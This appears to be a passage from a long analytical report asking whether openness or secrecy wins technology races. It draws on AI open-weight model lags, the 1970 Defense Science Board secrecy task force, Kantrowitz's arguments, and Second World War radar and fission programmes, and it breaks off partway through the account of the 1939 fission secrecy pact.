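# Do Open Coalitions Outpace Secretive Rivals in Strategic Technology Races?

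## What the claim says and how it can be tested

A technology race is a competition between teams to be first with a powerful technology. The reference entry *Technology race* gives weapons of mass destruction, spaceflight and advanced artificial intelligence (AI) as examples. The teams may be states, companies or groups of either, and each must decide how much of its work to show outsiders and whether to share it with partners. Openness means publishing results, designs or (in AI) a model's trained parameters, known as its weights, so that anyone, including rivals, can use them. Secrecy means withholding them, whether a state classifies them or a company guards them as trade secrets. A coalition is a group of states or organisations that pool people, money or knowledge, either openly or in secret.

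Many people believe that the open and cooperative side tends to win. The American Physical Society's *Balancing National Security Concerns with Scientific Openness* (1999) argued that the United States had sent its scientists and engineers freely around the world since the early post-war years, yet other countries had fallen further behind it, even in defence technology. The same article granted that very large American investment was a principal reason. This weakens the argument, since wealth may explain why a rich country that publishes a great deal is winning.

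### Two claims in one

A testable version of the claim is that if two groups start with equal budgets and equally able people, the group that publishes its results and pools its effort with others will progress faster than the group that works alone in secret. A well-matched pair in which the secretive group progressed just as fast would count against the claim, and a long series of such pairs would refute it.

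Even this version joins two claims. The first is that a developer that publishes its results moves faster than it would if it withheld them. The second is that several parties that pool their work move faster than they would working separately on the same total budget. The budget has to be held fixed because three states with a billion dollars each have three billion between them, and whatever they gain by outspending a lone rival is due to money rather than pooling. Comparing an open coalition with a secretive developer working alone changes both publication and pooling, so nobody can tell from the result which made the difference.

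History offers all four combinations:

| | Alone | In coalition |
|---|---|---|
| **Open** | Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model (2026) | Human Genome Project (1990–2003) |
| **Secret** | CORONA reconnaissance satellite (early Cold War) | Manhattan Project (1942–1946) |

In July 2026, the Chinese start-up Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3 as a model whose weights anyone could download. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) described it as by far the largest model of that kind. In the Human Genome Project, laboratories in six countries sequenced human DNA and put their data in public databases. *Secret Innovation* (Joseph and Poznansky, 2024) argues that the US government might have shelved CORONA, a Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) spy satellite, if its early advocates had been required to work in the open. The Manhattan Project built the first atomic bombs with British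 and Canadian partners. An essay from the Federation of American Scientists, an American policy organisation, calls secrecy the overriding factor in that project.

These labels are coarse. Developers who release a model's weights usually keep its training data to themselves. The Manhattan Project shared information with Britain and Canada that it withheld from the Soviet Union, then also an ally. A state that works "alone" may employ dozens of contractors. Nick Bostrom's *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017) treats openness as having several dimensions, each a matter of degree, and a developer can share its source code while saying little about its plans.

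The word "open" is also ambiguous. Joseph and Poznansky report broad agreement among scholars that openness spurs innovation, but this openness is mostly employees sharing ideas with colleagues inside one organisation. Its opposite is compartmentalisation, which limits each worker to the information needed for their own task. A company can let every engineer read all its documents and publish none of them, so findings about internal sharing do not settle whether publication is beneficial.

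Publication and pooling also affect each other. Bostrom considers a field in which every developer is perfectly closed and has to make every discovery and build every component in-house. Doubling the size of a group then more than doubles its odds of winning. Where everyone publishes, the winner may be whoever adds the last insight to a shared stock of ideas, and the odds rise only roughly in proportion to size. If Bostrom is right, pooling helps most when developers work in secret, so the success of a secret coalition would be a poor guide to what a coalition gains in a field where everyone publishes.

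### Three meanings of "outpace"

Saying that a group outpaces its rivals can mean that it moves faster than it would have under a different policy. Nobody can directly observe how fast it would have moved, so researchers have to estimate that from a similar group or from the years before a rule changed.

A group may also keep its lead over a rival. This depends only on the gap between them, so a group can stay ahead even when both progress slowly.

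A group may also be first to deploy, meaning first to put a working product into use. Joseph and Poznansky count a novel idea as an innovation only after it has gone through pilot testing and somebody has decided to develop and field it. Even an excellent prototype does not qualify if it stays in the laboratory.

The distance between leader and follower can be measured as a gap or a lag. The gap is the difference in performance, such as the range of a radar or the score of an AI model. The lag is how long ago the leader reached the follower's current level. Simple arithmetic shows how the two measures can lead to different conclusions, as can different meanings of "outpace".

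Suppose a leader is 10 units ahead of its rival and both gain 10 units a year. The leader was at the rival's current level a year ago, so the lag is 12 months, and it stays at 12 months if nothing changes. Then the leader starts to publish. Its progress rises to 12 units a year because outsiders find its mistakes and suggest improvements. The rival reads the same papers, and its progress rises to 13 units a year.

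| | At the start | After a year of secrecy | After a year of publishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader's level | 10 | 20 | 22 |
| Rival's level | 0 | 10 | 13 |
| Gap | 10 units | 10 units | 9 units |
| Lag | 12 months | 12 months | 9 months |

The lag is 9 months because the leader passed level 13 three months into the year. Publishing has made the leader faster by 2 units a year but has also reduced its lead. Bostrom expects this pattern in AI, where openness may speed up development and also make the race closer, because developers who share the same algorithms differ mainly in their data and their compute (the computing power used to train and run models).

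Who deploys first depends on the level a usable product requires. If that level is 70, the publishing leader reaches it in 5 years and the rival about four and a half months later. Under secrecy, the leader would have needed 6 years but would have won by 12 months. If the required level is 140, the rival overtakes the publishing leader just before reaching it.

Suppose publishing adds *a* units to the publisher's yearly progress and *b* units to the rival's. After *t* years, the publisher's lead differs from what it would have been under secrecy by (*a* − *b*) × *t* units. Openness therefore widens the lead only if the publisher gains more from it than the rival does. The physicist Arthur Kantrowitz (1989) used the same test in *The Weapon of Openness*, an essay named after a phrase of Niels Bohr's. He defined the weapon by its net contribution to a society's survival, and both he and Bohr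 believed that democracies pass this test.

The value of *a* may not be positive. If a law or professional norm forces every developer to publish, firms may find it harder to profit from their ideas and invest less in developing them. A single developer that chooses to publish does not weaken its competitors' incentives in the same way. Bostrom thinks voluntary publication is likely to speed progress, at least in basic research, but considers the effect of required publication ambiguous. Evidence about one therefore does not carry over to the other.

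The rule applies to the gap in units, but the lag in time can behave differently. If the leader advances 14 units a year instead of 12 and the rival stays at 13, the leader now gains more than the rival, and the gap widens to 11 units after a year. Yet the lag falls to about nine and a half months, because a faster leader covers each unit in less time. The lag returns to 12 months only in the fourth year and grows after that. An observer who checked the lag after one year would conclude that openness had hurt the leader, but would conclude the opposite after six.

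Lag is also a backward-looking measure. Estimating how long the follower will need to reach the leader's present level requires a forecast. For Kimi K3 and the best American models, scaling01 estimated the lag at about five months and the catch-up time at eight and a half to eleven months. The lag itself depends on which skill is measured and what counts as having caught up. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found in May 2026 that open-weight models trailed closed ones by four months on its general index, or by six under a stricter test of catching up. In October, its *Open-weight models* page gave a lag of six to seven months in cyber skills.

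Secrecy also makes the claim harder to test because it hides how advanced the leader is. The American company Anthropic launched its Mythos Preview model on 7 April 2026, but according to scaling01, its employees had had access to some version of it since 24 February. Dating the model by its launch could therefore introduce an error of six weeks, which is large when the whole lag is a matter of months.

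### What else could explain a win

Money is the most obvious rival explanation. The essay *Are you really in a race?*, which looks to the nuclear age for lessons about AI, puts the Manhattan Project's spending in its peak year at 0.4 per cent of American GDP. A project that well funded might beat a poorer one under almost any publication policy.

Talent is harder to control for, because openness can attract it. Bostrom observes that researchers prefer employers who let them publish, since papers build a reputation. An analyst who compared only equally talented teams would therefore miss part of the effect of openness. But talent also moves for reasons unrelated to publication. Physicists who fled Hitler, for example, strengthened the American bomb project.

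Markets also complicate the comparison. Countries with open scientific journals have often had competing firms and demanding customers as well, so a success credited to openness may really be due to customers who could buy elsewhere. War, by contrast, may make secrecy look more productive than it is, because it brings secrecy, urgency and enormous budgets all at once. In present-day AI, comparing Moonshot with the closed American laboratories also means comparing two countries, and scaling01 credits the American side with more compute, data and talent.

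Espionage makes it harder to compare open and secret programmes. *Are you really in a race?* attributes the speed of the Soviet bomb, which came four years after the American one, to immense espionage against the Manhattan Project. In the worked example, theft raises the rival's yearly progress even though the leader has published nothing. The leader loses part of its advantage, as it would by publishing, but gets no help from outside critics. The rival looks like a fast secret programme, although much of its speed came from the leader's work.

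Finally, some rivals never entered the race, and a lead over them is not evidence for any way of organising research. German leaders decided against a full atomic programme in 1942, but many scientists on the Manhattan Project believed they were racing Hitler. In the late 1950s, American officials feared that the Soviet Union would soon have hundreds of intercontinental missiles. The 1961 estimate put the number at four, against about forty American ones. Analysts can also underestimate a rival, as American analysts did when they expected the Soviet bomb to take a decade.

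### Why famous cases mislead

Another essay from the Federation of American Scientists names the Apollo programme, the Manhattan Project and the Human Genome Project as the great efforts that jump to mind. Far fewer people would think of the Human Brain Project, which set out to simulate a human brain on a computer, spent €1 billion over ten years and ended in 2023 without succeeding. Anyone who studies only the winners will find traits they share and be tempted to call them causes, even though the losers may have had them too. In *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get* (1990), the political scientist Barbara Geddes retested three well-regarded studies on cases chosen independently of their outcome, and reached a different conclusion each time.

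Secrecy makes this worse because it affects which failures become known. Imagine 100 open projects and 100 secret ones, with 20 successes in each group. Historians can count all the open projects. The 20 secret successes become known when somebody uses the weapon or flies the satellite, but only 10 of the 80 secret failures surface, through a leak or an inquiry. The known record then shows 20 successes in 30 secret projects, against 20 in 100 open ones, so secrecy appears to more than triple the chance of success although it had no effect. Waldner and Smith describe the same problem in research on states in *Survivorship Bias in Comparative Politics*, where the factor under study can affect which states survive to enter the data.

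The bias can also make secrecy look less successful than it is. An intelligence agency that breaks a rival's code has good reason to keep quiet, so some secret successes also stay hidden for decades. Secret agencies may also take on a different mix of projects. Joseph and Poznansky argue that secrecy lets researchers try risky ideas that a manager in an open institution would reject. On their account, it produced CORONA as well as MKULTRA, the CIA's attempt to master mind control, so a fair count has to include both successes and failures.

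Famous races are unusual even among successful technologies. *Most Technologies Aren't Races*, an essay on the idea of an AI race with China, points out that Thomas Edison may have "won" electricity without giving America any lasting advantage, and that every developed country now has it. Many of the famous races were over weapons, because a short lead in weapons can matter a great deal. For most other inventions, it is more useful to ask how fast the whole field moved. To reduce the bias toward famous cases, researchers can choose cases from a record made at the start, such as a patent application or a budget line, and follow all of them to the end, including those that came to nothing.

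## The argument that secrecy slows the side that uses it

Advocates of openness often quote a remark by the Danish physicist Niels Bohr. Kantrowitz's 1989 essay opens with a version in which secrecy is a dictatorship's best weapon, but "the best weapon of a democracy should be the weapon of openness". Kantrowitz gave no source and dated the phrase only to the years after the Second World War.

The Defense Science Board (1970), a committee of scientists and engineers that advises the Pentagon, had printed an earlier version in the report of its Task Force on Secrecy. One unnamed member recalled Bohr saying soon after the war that secrecy works well for a closed society but, in the long run, much less well for an open one. He thought an open society should treat openness as one of its strongest weapons, because openness speeds mutual understanding and lowers the barriers to rapid development.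 This is a secondhand paraphrase, printed about 25 years after Bohr spoke.

In a 1996 interview, *A negative influence by Bohr and working in secret*, the physicist Edward Teller traced this opinion back to the beginning of American work on nuclear fission. He remembered Bohr taking his colleagues aside one by one to tell them that secrecy had never worked and never would, and that nobody could build an atomic bomb without turning a whole country into a factory. They continued to work in secret despite his objections.

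The remark does not appear in the Niels Bohr Archive's *Some Niels Bohr quotations*, but that list has only seven entries, so the absence proves little. Bohr's open letter to the United Nations, which the Nuclear Museum excerpts, called for mutual openness between states as a condition of common security, not for one side to open up in order to outrun the other. Bohr clearly distrusted secrecy, but it is less certain that he used the famous wording, and people who quoted him later may have made it more about competition.

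### What the Seitz task force concluded

The Board set up the task force in late 1969 under the physicist Frederick Seitz. Its nine members included Teller, who was famous for his part in the hydrogen bomb. The Pentagon wanted to know whether classification kept military information from potential enemies, and for how long.

Seitz's task force guessed that tightly controlled information would stay secret for perhaps five years on average, but warned the Pentagon not to count on more than one year for anything vital. A rival might steal the information or work it out independently. The Soviet Union had soon learned about the wartime bomb project despite very strict security, and Britain and China had both developed hydrogen bombs quickly. According to the task force, nobody had ever managed to hide a truly important discovery, such as that an atomic bomb can work.

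The case for secrecy depends heavily on how long secrets last. A secret that leaks only postpones the rival's gain, while the side that keeps it goes without outside help every year. In the earlier race, the leader starts 10 units ahead, and publishing adds 2 units a year to its progress and 3 to the rival's. We can add leaks to that race by assuming that secrets get out after a fixed delay and then help the rival as much as published results would.

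| | Lead if the leader publishes | Lead if secrets last one year | Lead if secrets last five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| After 1 year | 9 units | 10 units | 10 units |
| After 2 years | 8 units | 7 units | 10 units |
| After 4 years | 6 units | 1 unit | 10 units |
| After 8 years | 2 units | Rival leads by 11 | 1 unit |

If secrets last *d* years, publishing leaves the leader better off once more than *b* × *d* / *a* years have passed, where *a* is the leader's yearly gain from publishing and *b* the rival's. This threshold is a year and a half when secrets last one year, and seven and a half years when they last five. Publishing can therefore be the better policy even when the rival gains more from it each year, if secrets leak quickly and the race is long. If the rival obtains only some of the secrets, or garbled versions of them, secrecy does better than in the table.

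The Defense Science Board task force also thought that classification might sometimes hide more from friends than from enemies. A determined and unscrupulous adversary can usually get through an open society's barriers, which work best against friends who respect them and rivals too incompetent to be dangerous. The barriers also stop information from moving within the country that set them up.

The members gave three examples of technologies they believed had gained from openness. They wrote that the American lead in microwave electronics and computing grew after the government decided in 1946 to release its wartime research. Work on peaceful nuclear reactors sped up after officials declassified the field in the mid-1950s. The members also doubted that the transistor's development would have gone so well if most of the research had been secret.

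None of the three examples includes a comparison. Opening a field to companies also brings in private money and new customers, and the task force did not try to separate those effects from the effect of shared knowledge. The 1946 example has long been repeated anyway. Arvin Quist included it in *Some Adverse Impacts of Classification*, part of a handbook for officials who classify nuclear information, but only as something others had said.

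The historian George Dyson gave a different list in *Secrecy versus Openness* (2014), judging that Teller's criticism of secrecy had proved correct for digital computing, satellite reconnaissance and GPS. Satellite reconnaissance is a harder case because it includes CORONA, a spy satellite that Joseph and Poznansky think might never have survived without secrecy. Both judgements could be right if secrecy protected the idea at the start and openness spread its benefits later.

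### What should stay secret

Seitz and his colleagues wanted the Pentagon to cut the volume of classified scientific and technical information by perhaps 90 per cent. It could do this by classifying less and setting an expiry date on whatever it did classify. Under the rules of the time, much of the technical information marked Top Secret took twelve years to become public. The task force suggested one to five years as a general guideline. It also expected officials to protect secrets better if they had far fewer of them.

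The Defense Science Board task force would have kept research and early development mostly open. Secrecy would begin when a project neared the blueprint stage, with its detailed drawings and special manufacturing techniques, and officials could relax it once the weapon was in service and thousands of people knew about it. The task force also accepted secrecy for operational plans, unrepaired weaknesses, intelligence sources and diplomatic negotiations.

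Publishing war plans, such as the patrol routes of missile submarines, would tell an enemy where to look, and no outside physicist could use them to improve the submarines. In the terms of the worked example, *b* is large and *a* is close to zero. The task force thought the reverse was true of a new result in basic physics, because many outsiders can build on it and a capable rival will soon find it anyway. Blueprints fall in between, but the members warned that restricting even these might hold back domestic manufacturers at least as much as foreign ones willing to spy.

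Some members would have gone much further. The group as a whole noted that the United States might gain more than it lost from complete openness, even if no other country followed. It dropped the idea as impractical because neither Congress nor the public would accept it.

These were the judgements of experienced people, who did not present them as measurements. They introduced their estimate of how long secrets last with the words "one may guess". They did not study the financial cost of secrecy, and they had only enough time and staff to examine a few cases of classification in detail. Long afterwards, when the National Academies reviewed classification at the US Department of Energy, the department put its direct costs at nearly $100 million a year, but the reviewers found the indirect costs, including lost productivity, very difficult to quantify.

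Teller also came to the task force with a view close to the one it reached. In May 1963, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Teller Asks Release Of Secrets by U.S*, he urged the country to abandon secrecy unilaterally while holding back blueprints and deployments. He joked that the Russians probably knew all of America's secrets, including those the United States would discover in the next few years. He used nearly the same line in 1982, in Reason's *The Secrecy Charade*, but applied it only to military fields in which he thought the Soviet Union was ahead. The joke should not be taken as an estimate of how fast secrets leak.

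### How secrecy could damage a project from within

The task force had said that classification stifles criticism but had not explained in much detail how. Kantrowitz, who had run an industrial research laboratory, offered an explanation in *The Weapon of Openness*. He limited his claim to military technology in a long peacetime rivalry and based it on the philosopher Karl Popper's view that science progresses by trial and the elimination of error. In this view, people propose ideas, most of which are wrong, and progress depends on how quickly someone identifies the wrong ones.

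Secrecy slows a project first by limiting its supply of ideas. Any hierarchy resists a really new proposal, so its inventor usually has to win support outside before the people at the top will listen. In a secret project, an insider with an unpopular idea is not allowed to take it elsewhere, and outsiders do not know what the project needs.

Quist described other ways a secret project loses ideas. Scientists repeat work because they cannot know that others have already done it. Secrecy can also keep results from reaching other fields that could use them, as medicine used X-rays, a discovery in physics, to treat cancer. In an open laboratory, one well-connected person often picks up news from outside and passes it to colleagues, but Quist found no sign of anyone in this role in classified fields, where information moved mostly through written reports. Internal rules on compartmentalisation,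 separate from any refusal to publish, can even prevent two scientists in different groups of the same organisation from discussing a shared problem.

Kantrowitz distinguished ordinary errors, which people can correct without embarrassing anyone important, from cherished errors, which powerful people protect for the sake of prestige, politics or money. A secret project can correct a faulty calculation, but it has much more trouble correcting a faulty design that its director has spent five years defending.

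In open science, critics can challenge a popular but mistaken idea in journals and at public meetings, where a junior researcher with good data can beat a famous opponent. Inside a secret project, political power decides the same dispute, even if everyone still argues in scientific terms. Kantrowitz's example was the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's plan for a shield against nuclear missiles. A technical choice could determine whether money went to Ohio or Texas, and the project could lose part of its budget if its leaders admitted a weakness. The leaders therefore had reasons to choose badly, and outside scientists didn't have enough information to object.

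Finally, Kantrowitz argued that this damage grows. Reagan's 1982 order on classification forbade officials to use secrecy to hide lawbreaking, inefficiency or embarrassment, and Kantrowitz read the ban as a list of secrecy's practical uses. When an official gets away with classifying a failure to hide it, colleagues do the same. As this becomes normal, the rules become harder to enforce, so the abuse spreads faster. People can also carry the habit from one secret project to the next.

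If the argument is right, secrecy should slow some projects more than others. A project that makes a small improvement to a known design can mostly follow a plan, and Kantrowitz thought openness would matter less there. Openness should help most when the planned advance is large and the team is bound to make serious mistakes. One could test this by checking whether secret projects fall further behind open ones as the work becomes more novel.

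His historical evidence was much thinner. He observed that technology had advanced fastest in western Europe and America from the industrial revolution onwards, where societies were most open, and inferred that openness had helped them survive. But those societies also had competing firms and growing wealth. He also cited a dispute over public research in cryptography, arguing that a handful of outsiders could find what a large secret agency had missed. He warned readers that researchers, himself included, have a strong initial bias towards openness because they are rewarded for publishing.

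As a remedy, Kantrowitz proposed running cheap, unclassified academic programmes alongside the secret ones, to study the same questions without access to the secret results. For missile defence, the military would hide the design of its decoys, since an enemy who knew it could tell them from real warheads. University scientists would openly study how to tell decoys from warheads in general, so that the public could judge whether a missile shield was likely to work.

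### Why secrecy can work in an emergency

The Manhattan Project was secret and very fast, an apparent counterexample that Kantrowitz explained by arguing that corruption takes time to spread. The American war laboratories were new, and their recruits brought habits from open universities that left little room for using secrecy to win promotions or defeat a rival agency. Such a group can hide its work from the enemy for a short time without much of the internal damage that secrecy causes. He was convinced that the results would have been quite different if the country had entered the war with a mature secrecy system.

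If the benefits of secrecy arrive early and are easy to see, while the harms build up slowly and are hard to see, leaders will tend to keep a secret programme going long after it has stopped being useful. Its early successes will eventually become public and make its reputation, but its later failures may remain classified.

The answer also makes the theory harder to refute, because a defender can call any successful secret project young and any failing one corrupted. Kantrowitz did not say how many years the healthy period lasts, and unless someone sets that number in advance, almost any record will fit the theory.

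### Why private firms can innovate in secret

Will Bradshaw, a biologist who found much of Kantrowitz's case persuasive, pointed out a large gap in it. If secrecy protects cherished errors and corrupts institutions, it should harm companies too. Yet companies in open societies seldom show outsiders products in development, and many of them innovate very well.

One reply is that customers partly replace outside critics. A company can ignore a flaw in secret for a year or two, but once the product is on sale, buyers compare it with others, and the flaw costs the company money. Kantrowitz hinted at this when he questioned operations that escape both public scrutiny and the control of a free market. A classified weapons project may escape both for decades, because its only customer cannot easily compare the weapon with a rival design and may never use it in war.

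Firms also tend to guard know-how. Teller wrote in Reason that nobody can hide laws of nature for long, but industries have protected know-how for long periods. He argued that a secret that fits into a few sentences will soon get out, whereas complicated information is hard to pass on even when somebody wants to. Much know-how is tacit knowledge, skill that people learn through practice and personal contact and that documents do not fully convey. Companies that guard their production methods while drawing on published science are doing roughly what the Seitz task force recommended for the Pentagon.

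These replies preserve the argument but also change it. If customers can correct a secretive firm, the damage comes from the lack of any outside check, and publication is only one way to provide one. A government might get some of the same benefit by paying two secret teams to compete, or by giving independent inspectors full access. A company whose research is many years from a saleable product has no customers to correct it, so secrecy may harm it as much as it harms a government laboratory.

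### Telling friends but not rivals

Gregory Lewis, a biosecurity researcher, replied to Bradshaw by objecting more generally that a list of the ways secrecy can do harm is not enough to decide how much secrecy to have. He thought the choice between publishing and hiding was often too crude. He proposed selective disclosure, which means releasing information in whatever way most favours well-intentioned people over dangerous ones.

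This reasoning often favors publication, which makes sense if nobody dangerous is interested, if the dangerous people cannot use the information or already have it, or if there is no narrower way to reach the people who need it. Otherwise, a private channel may be better. For example, a researcher who finds a flaw in widely used software can tell the manufacturer first and publish after the repair. But as Lewis acknowledged, other defenders then learn of the flaw late, while criminals may already be trading it among themselves.

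In the worked example, selective disclosure is meant to keep most of *a* while reducing *b*. The Seitz task force feared that classification was doing the reverse, excluding friends without stopping spies. In *Reason* in 1982, Teller proposed sharing secrets with allies and keeping them jointly for the short time that any secret lasts. He admitted that this might make them somewhat easier for the Soviet Union to steal, but he expected the gain in cooperation to outweigh that risk. Each additional partner brings new ideas but could also leak the secret, so whether sharing helps depends on who the partners are.

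### Fixed cost or steady decay

Lewis agreed with Bradshaw that secrecy harms an organisation's performance, but disputed that the harm inevitably grows. If the loss is a constant share of performance, a government can weigh it against the benefit and may reasonably decide to accept it indefinitely, but if the loss increases every year, even a very useful secret programme eventually does more harm than good. Suppose secrecy brings a benefit worth 10 per cent of an agency's output. If the loss is fixed at 5 per cent, the agency should stay secret. If it starts at zero and rises by one percentage point a year, the agency should open up after ten years.

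Lewis observed that the US National Security Agency, the big defence contractors and other organisations had done secret technical work for decades, and he saw no dramatic decline between the 1950s and the 1980s. He conceded that this was a rough impression. Budgets may have grown quickly enough to hide a decline, and the same organisations might have done even better in the open. But he argued that those who believe in such a decline have to show it, and Bradshaw accepted that this was probably the main uncertainty between them.

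Some testimony, though weak, suggests that secret laboratories decline. The Defense Science Board task force heard in 1970 that highly classified laboratories were finding it increasingly hard to recruit brilliant people, and one member predicted that American weapons research would be little better than mediocre within ten years if the trend continued. But this was during the Vietnam War, when many academics wanted nothing to do with military work, secret or not.

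Better evidence would have to separate the effect of secrecy from the effect of age, since open organisations also grow slow and bureaucratic. A researcher could follow secret and open organisations with similar tasks and budgets for several decades and fit an equation such as

performance = *k* + *β* × secret + *γ* × age + *δ* × (secret × age),

where *k* is the performance of a new open organisation, "secret" is 1 for a secret organisation and 0 for an open one, and age is in years. A fixed cost would appear as a negative *β* with *δ* at zero. Steady decay would appear as a negative *δ*, and Kantrowitz's view of emergencies implies that *β* is small.

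If every new organisation would score 100 in the open and age alone took away one point a year, an open organisation would score 70 after 30 years. If secrecy took away a fixed 10 points, a secret organisation would fall from 90 to 60 and stay 10 points behind the open one. If secrecy instead took away an extra point each year, the secret organisation would fall from 100 to 40 and end up 30 points behind. Someone who studied only secret organisations would see a decline in both cases and could easily blame secrecy for what was partly the effect of age.

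A government could offer another test by opening a laboratory that had been secret for 30 years. A fixed handicap from secrecy should disappear soon after outsiders gained access, but bad habits would take years to fade. A ministry could also give the same problem to an old secret agency and a newly recruited secret team with equal money and talent. If Kantrowitz's theory is right, the new team should win, whereas a fixed handicap would slow both equally.

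Any such study would also need the records of secret projects that failed. The expiry dates that Seitz's group wanted would help to supply them, because officials would set the dates before anyone knew how a project would turn out. The study would equally need to cover organisations that have worked in secret for decades, because only they can show which of the two accounts is right. The laboratories that the United States created for the Second World War were only a few years old when it ended, so even their greatest wartime successes fit both accounts.

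## Secret wartime coalitions that built radar and the atomic bomb

During the Second World War, Britain and the United States developed radar and the atomic bomb together and tried to keep both from their enemies. Germany and Japan also worked on both in secret but shared very little with each other. Neither side published its work, so publication cannot explain why one did better. This makes these programmes a fairer test of pooling than most famous cases. *Technological Innovation During Protracted War* (2015), a study for the Office of the Secretary of Defense, compares all four countries using historians' books.

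### Radar and the Tizard Mission

Radar detects ships and aircraft by sending out radio waves and picking up their echoes. When war broke out in 1939, German radar sets had finer resolution and were sturdier than any other country's. Britain's coastal stations used nearly obsolete technology, but only Britain had an air defence that could act on what radar showed. Starting in 1936, scientists and Royal Air Force officers had spent two years at Biggin Hill airfield learning together to discard false reports, plot a bomber's course and direct fighters to intercept it.

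Most sets of the time used wavelengths of between half a metre and several metres, which required large antennas. The width of a radar beam, in radians, is roughly

beam width ≈ wavelength / antenna width.

A radar with a wavelength of 1.5 metres needs an antenna 15 metres across to produce a beam six degrees wide. At 10 centimetres, a one-metre antenna is enough, and an aircraft can carry it. American engineers were trying to build centimetre-wave radar but could not generate enough power. German researchers had explored these wavelengths systematically before anyone else and had run into the same problem. In January 1939, German officials decided to concentrate on longer waves.

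Two scientists at the University of Birmingham overcame the problem with the cavity magnetron. A magnetic field sweeps electrons past hollows in a copper block, making the hollows resonate, much as a bottle hums when somebody blows across its mouth. The device was small and produced powerful pulses at a wavelength of about 10 centimetres, although its inventors did not really understand how it worked.

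In July 1940, Britain offered to exchange technical secrets with the still-neutral United States. The chemist Sir Henry Tizard, who chaired the committee behind Britain's radar, led a mission to America that September. His colleagues revealed the magnetron at an informal dinner. Over the next three weeks, according to MIT Lincoln Laboratory, they and an American committee on microwaves planned the basic structure of a joint programme. The visitors recommended a large central laboratory staffed by civilian scientists, as in Britain. The Americans then set up the Radiation Laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT).

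The laboratory employed more than 4,000 people at its peak, according to *The World War II Crisis Innovation Model* (Gross and Sampat, 2022). It produced 150 radar systems during the war, including sets that helped night fighters find bombers, aimed anti-aircraft guns and located surfaced submarines. The US Navy also copied British methods for directing fighters, including the standard vocabulary.

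Nobody can say when the Americans would have invented their own magnetron, but the exchange gave them a device they had been unable to make and several years of operating experience. The British gained access to factories and staff they could not have provided themselves. Part of the benefit came from American money, which would have helped even without an exchange, but the magnetron cost the Americans almost nothing and redirected their whole programme.

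### Rivals who would not share

The German navy developed an excellent early-warning radar, later called Freya, and did not tell the air force about it. Hermann Göring, who commanded the air force, was furious when he saw it in July 1938. The navy replied that the air force could invent its own. The air force bought some sets anyway, and the navy spent the rest of the war trying to disrupt the air force's dealings with the manufacturer. To protect the secret, the navy also kept manuals and circuit diagrams off its ships. This was partly why the crew of the *Graf Spee* needed a week to repair the ship's radar when it failed in October 1939.

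In Japan, the army and navy ran separate programmes, and manufacturers needed permission to pass information from one to the other. The two services' systems for telling friendly aircraft from enemy ones used different frequencies. Civilian scientists who designed naval radar could not board the ships that carried it. In 1926 the Japanese engineer Hidetsugu Yagi had invented an antenna that both Britain and America later used in their early airborne radar. Although Yagi's work was public, the Japanese military did not realise how useful the antenna was for radar until its troops captured British equipment in Singapore in 1942.

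The alliance with Germany did little for Japanese radar. Germany feared the Allies would capture anything it sent, so for most of the war it gave Japan only information it believed the Allies already had. Japan arranged to copy the German Würzburg radar but built only three sets and put only one into operation. By the end of the war, Japanese radar was at about the level of British radar in 1940 or American radar in 1942, a lag of three to five years.

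Divisions explain only part of this. By one estimate, Japan had 5 to 10 per cent of the research staff that a full radar programme needed, and American investigators mainly blamed its high command for failing to see radar's importance. Germany is a better comparison, because its scientists and electrical firms were among the best in the world. Its armed services wasted effort competing with each other, but its leaders also grew complacent and gave up the research on short waves that it most needed.

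A single crash could expose even a closely guarded radar secret. In February 1943, German forces shot down a bomber near Rotterdam that was carrying H2S, a new British radar for finding targets at night. It was only the second mission with the device. German engineers had a prototype copy ready for testing within six months, and by the end of the year German night fighters could home in on H2S signals. By late 1944, Germany had largely caught up technically, but it no longer had enough aircraft to benefit.

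Secrecy could also delay the use of a weapon that both sides already had. British researchers found in 1941 that strips of aluminium foil dropped from aircraft would fill enemy radar screens with false echoes. Commanders planned to use the strips in May 1942 but waited 14 months, until July 1943, because they feared that the Germans would copy the idea. The Germans had already invented it too and, for the same reason, had forbidden their own scientists to study it. When the British dropped the foil over Hamburg, it worked well, partly because the ban had left the defenders unprepared.

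### Publishing the radar research

The Radiation Laboratory was part of a wider research effort under the Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD), the American agency that organised civilian science for the war. After the laboratory closed at the end of 1945, its staff's findings appeared in a 28-volume series. According to the foreword, OSRD wanted to help future researchers with related problems.

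Wallerstein (1982), in *The Historical Context of National Security Concerns About Science and Technology*, judged that the release was "of enormous benefit" to universities and industry. The Seitz task force had made a similar claim about American electronics in 1970. But Wallerstein added that the benefit extended abroad, including to the Soviet Union, so the release also helped a rival. He warned that he could not check every event in his account in detail.

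There are better statistics on the wartime spending. OSRD spent over $536 million on research and development, and ten states received about 90 per cent of the money. Gross and Sampat found that this investment shaped the direction of later American innovation and helped technology hubs grow around the country. This is strong evidence that the programme had lasting effects, but it does not isolate the effect of publication. The regions that received the most money also kept trained engineers, equipment and contacts, which would have helped even if the volumes had stayed secret.

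OSRD tightly restricted its broader summary reports and printed only 250 copies. A historian could test whether publication mattered by comparing later patents in the fields that the published volumes covered with patents in similar fields that stayed restricted. If it did, patenting should have grown faster in the published fields, and firms with no former Radiation Laboratory staff should have shared in that growth.

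### When physicists tried to keep fission secret

Late in 1938, chemists in Berlin split the uranium nucleus, a process called fission. A neutron, one of the particles inside a nucleus, can trigger it. If each fission releases neutrons that split more nuclei, the reaction can sustain itself. If an average of *k* neutrons from each fission cause another fission, one fission leads to *k*ⁿ fissions after *n* rounds. The reaction dies out if *k* is below 1 and grows very quickly if *k* is well above 1.

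The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard had feared an atomic bomb for years. Early in 1939, he and a few fellow refugees in America proposed a pact to keep fission research secret, as the historian Spencer Weart recounts in *Scientists with a secret* (1976). Physicists would send their fission papers to journals to establish who made each discovery first, but the journals would not print them. Cooperating laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange the manuscripts privately. The pact fits this report's definition of a secret coalition, although it was formed by scientists without any government.

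The effort to keep the research secret nearly succeeded. Leading British physicists promised support, and Niels Bohr agreed to take part despite his doubts. Enrico Fermi, who was doing similar experiments at Columbia University in New York, disliked secrecy but accepted the majority's wish. Frédéric Joliot's group in Paris refused. Joliot believed in open science, and his team thought someone else would publish first and win the credit and the funding. A misleading news report also led the French to think an American group had already revealed the main result.

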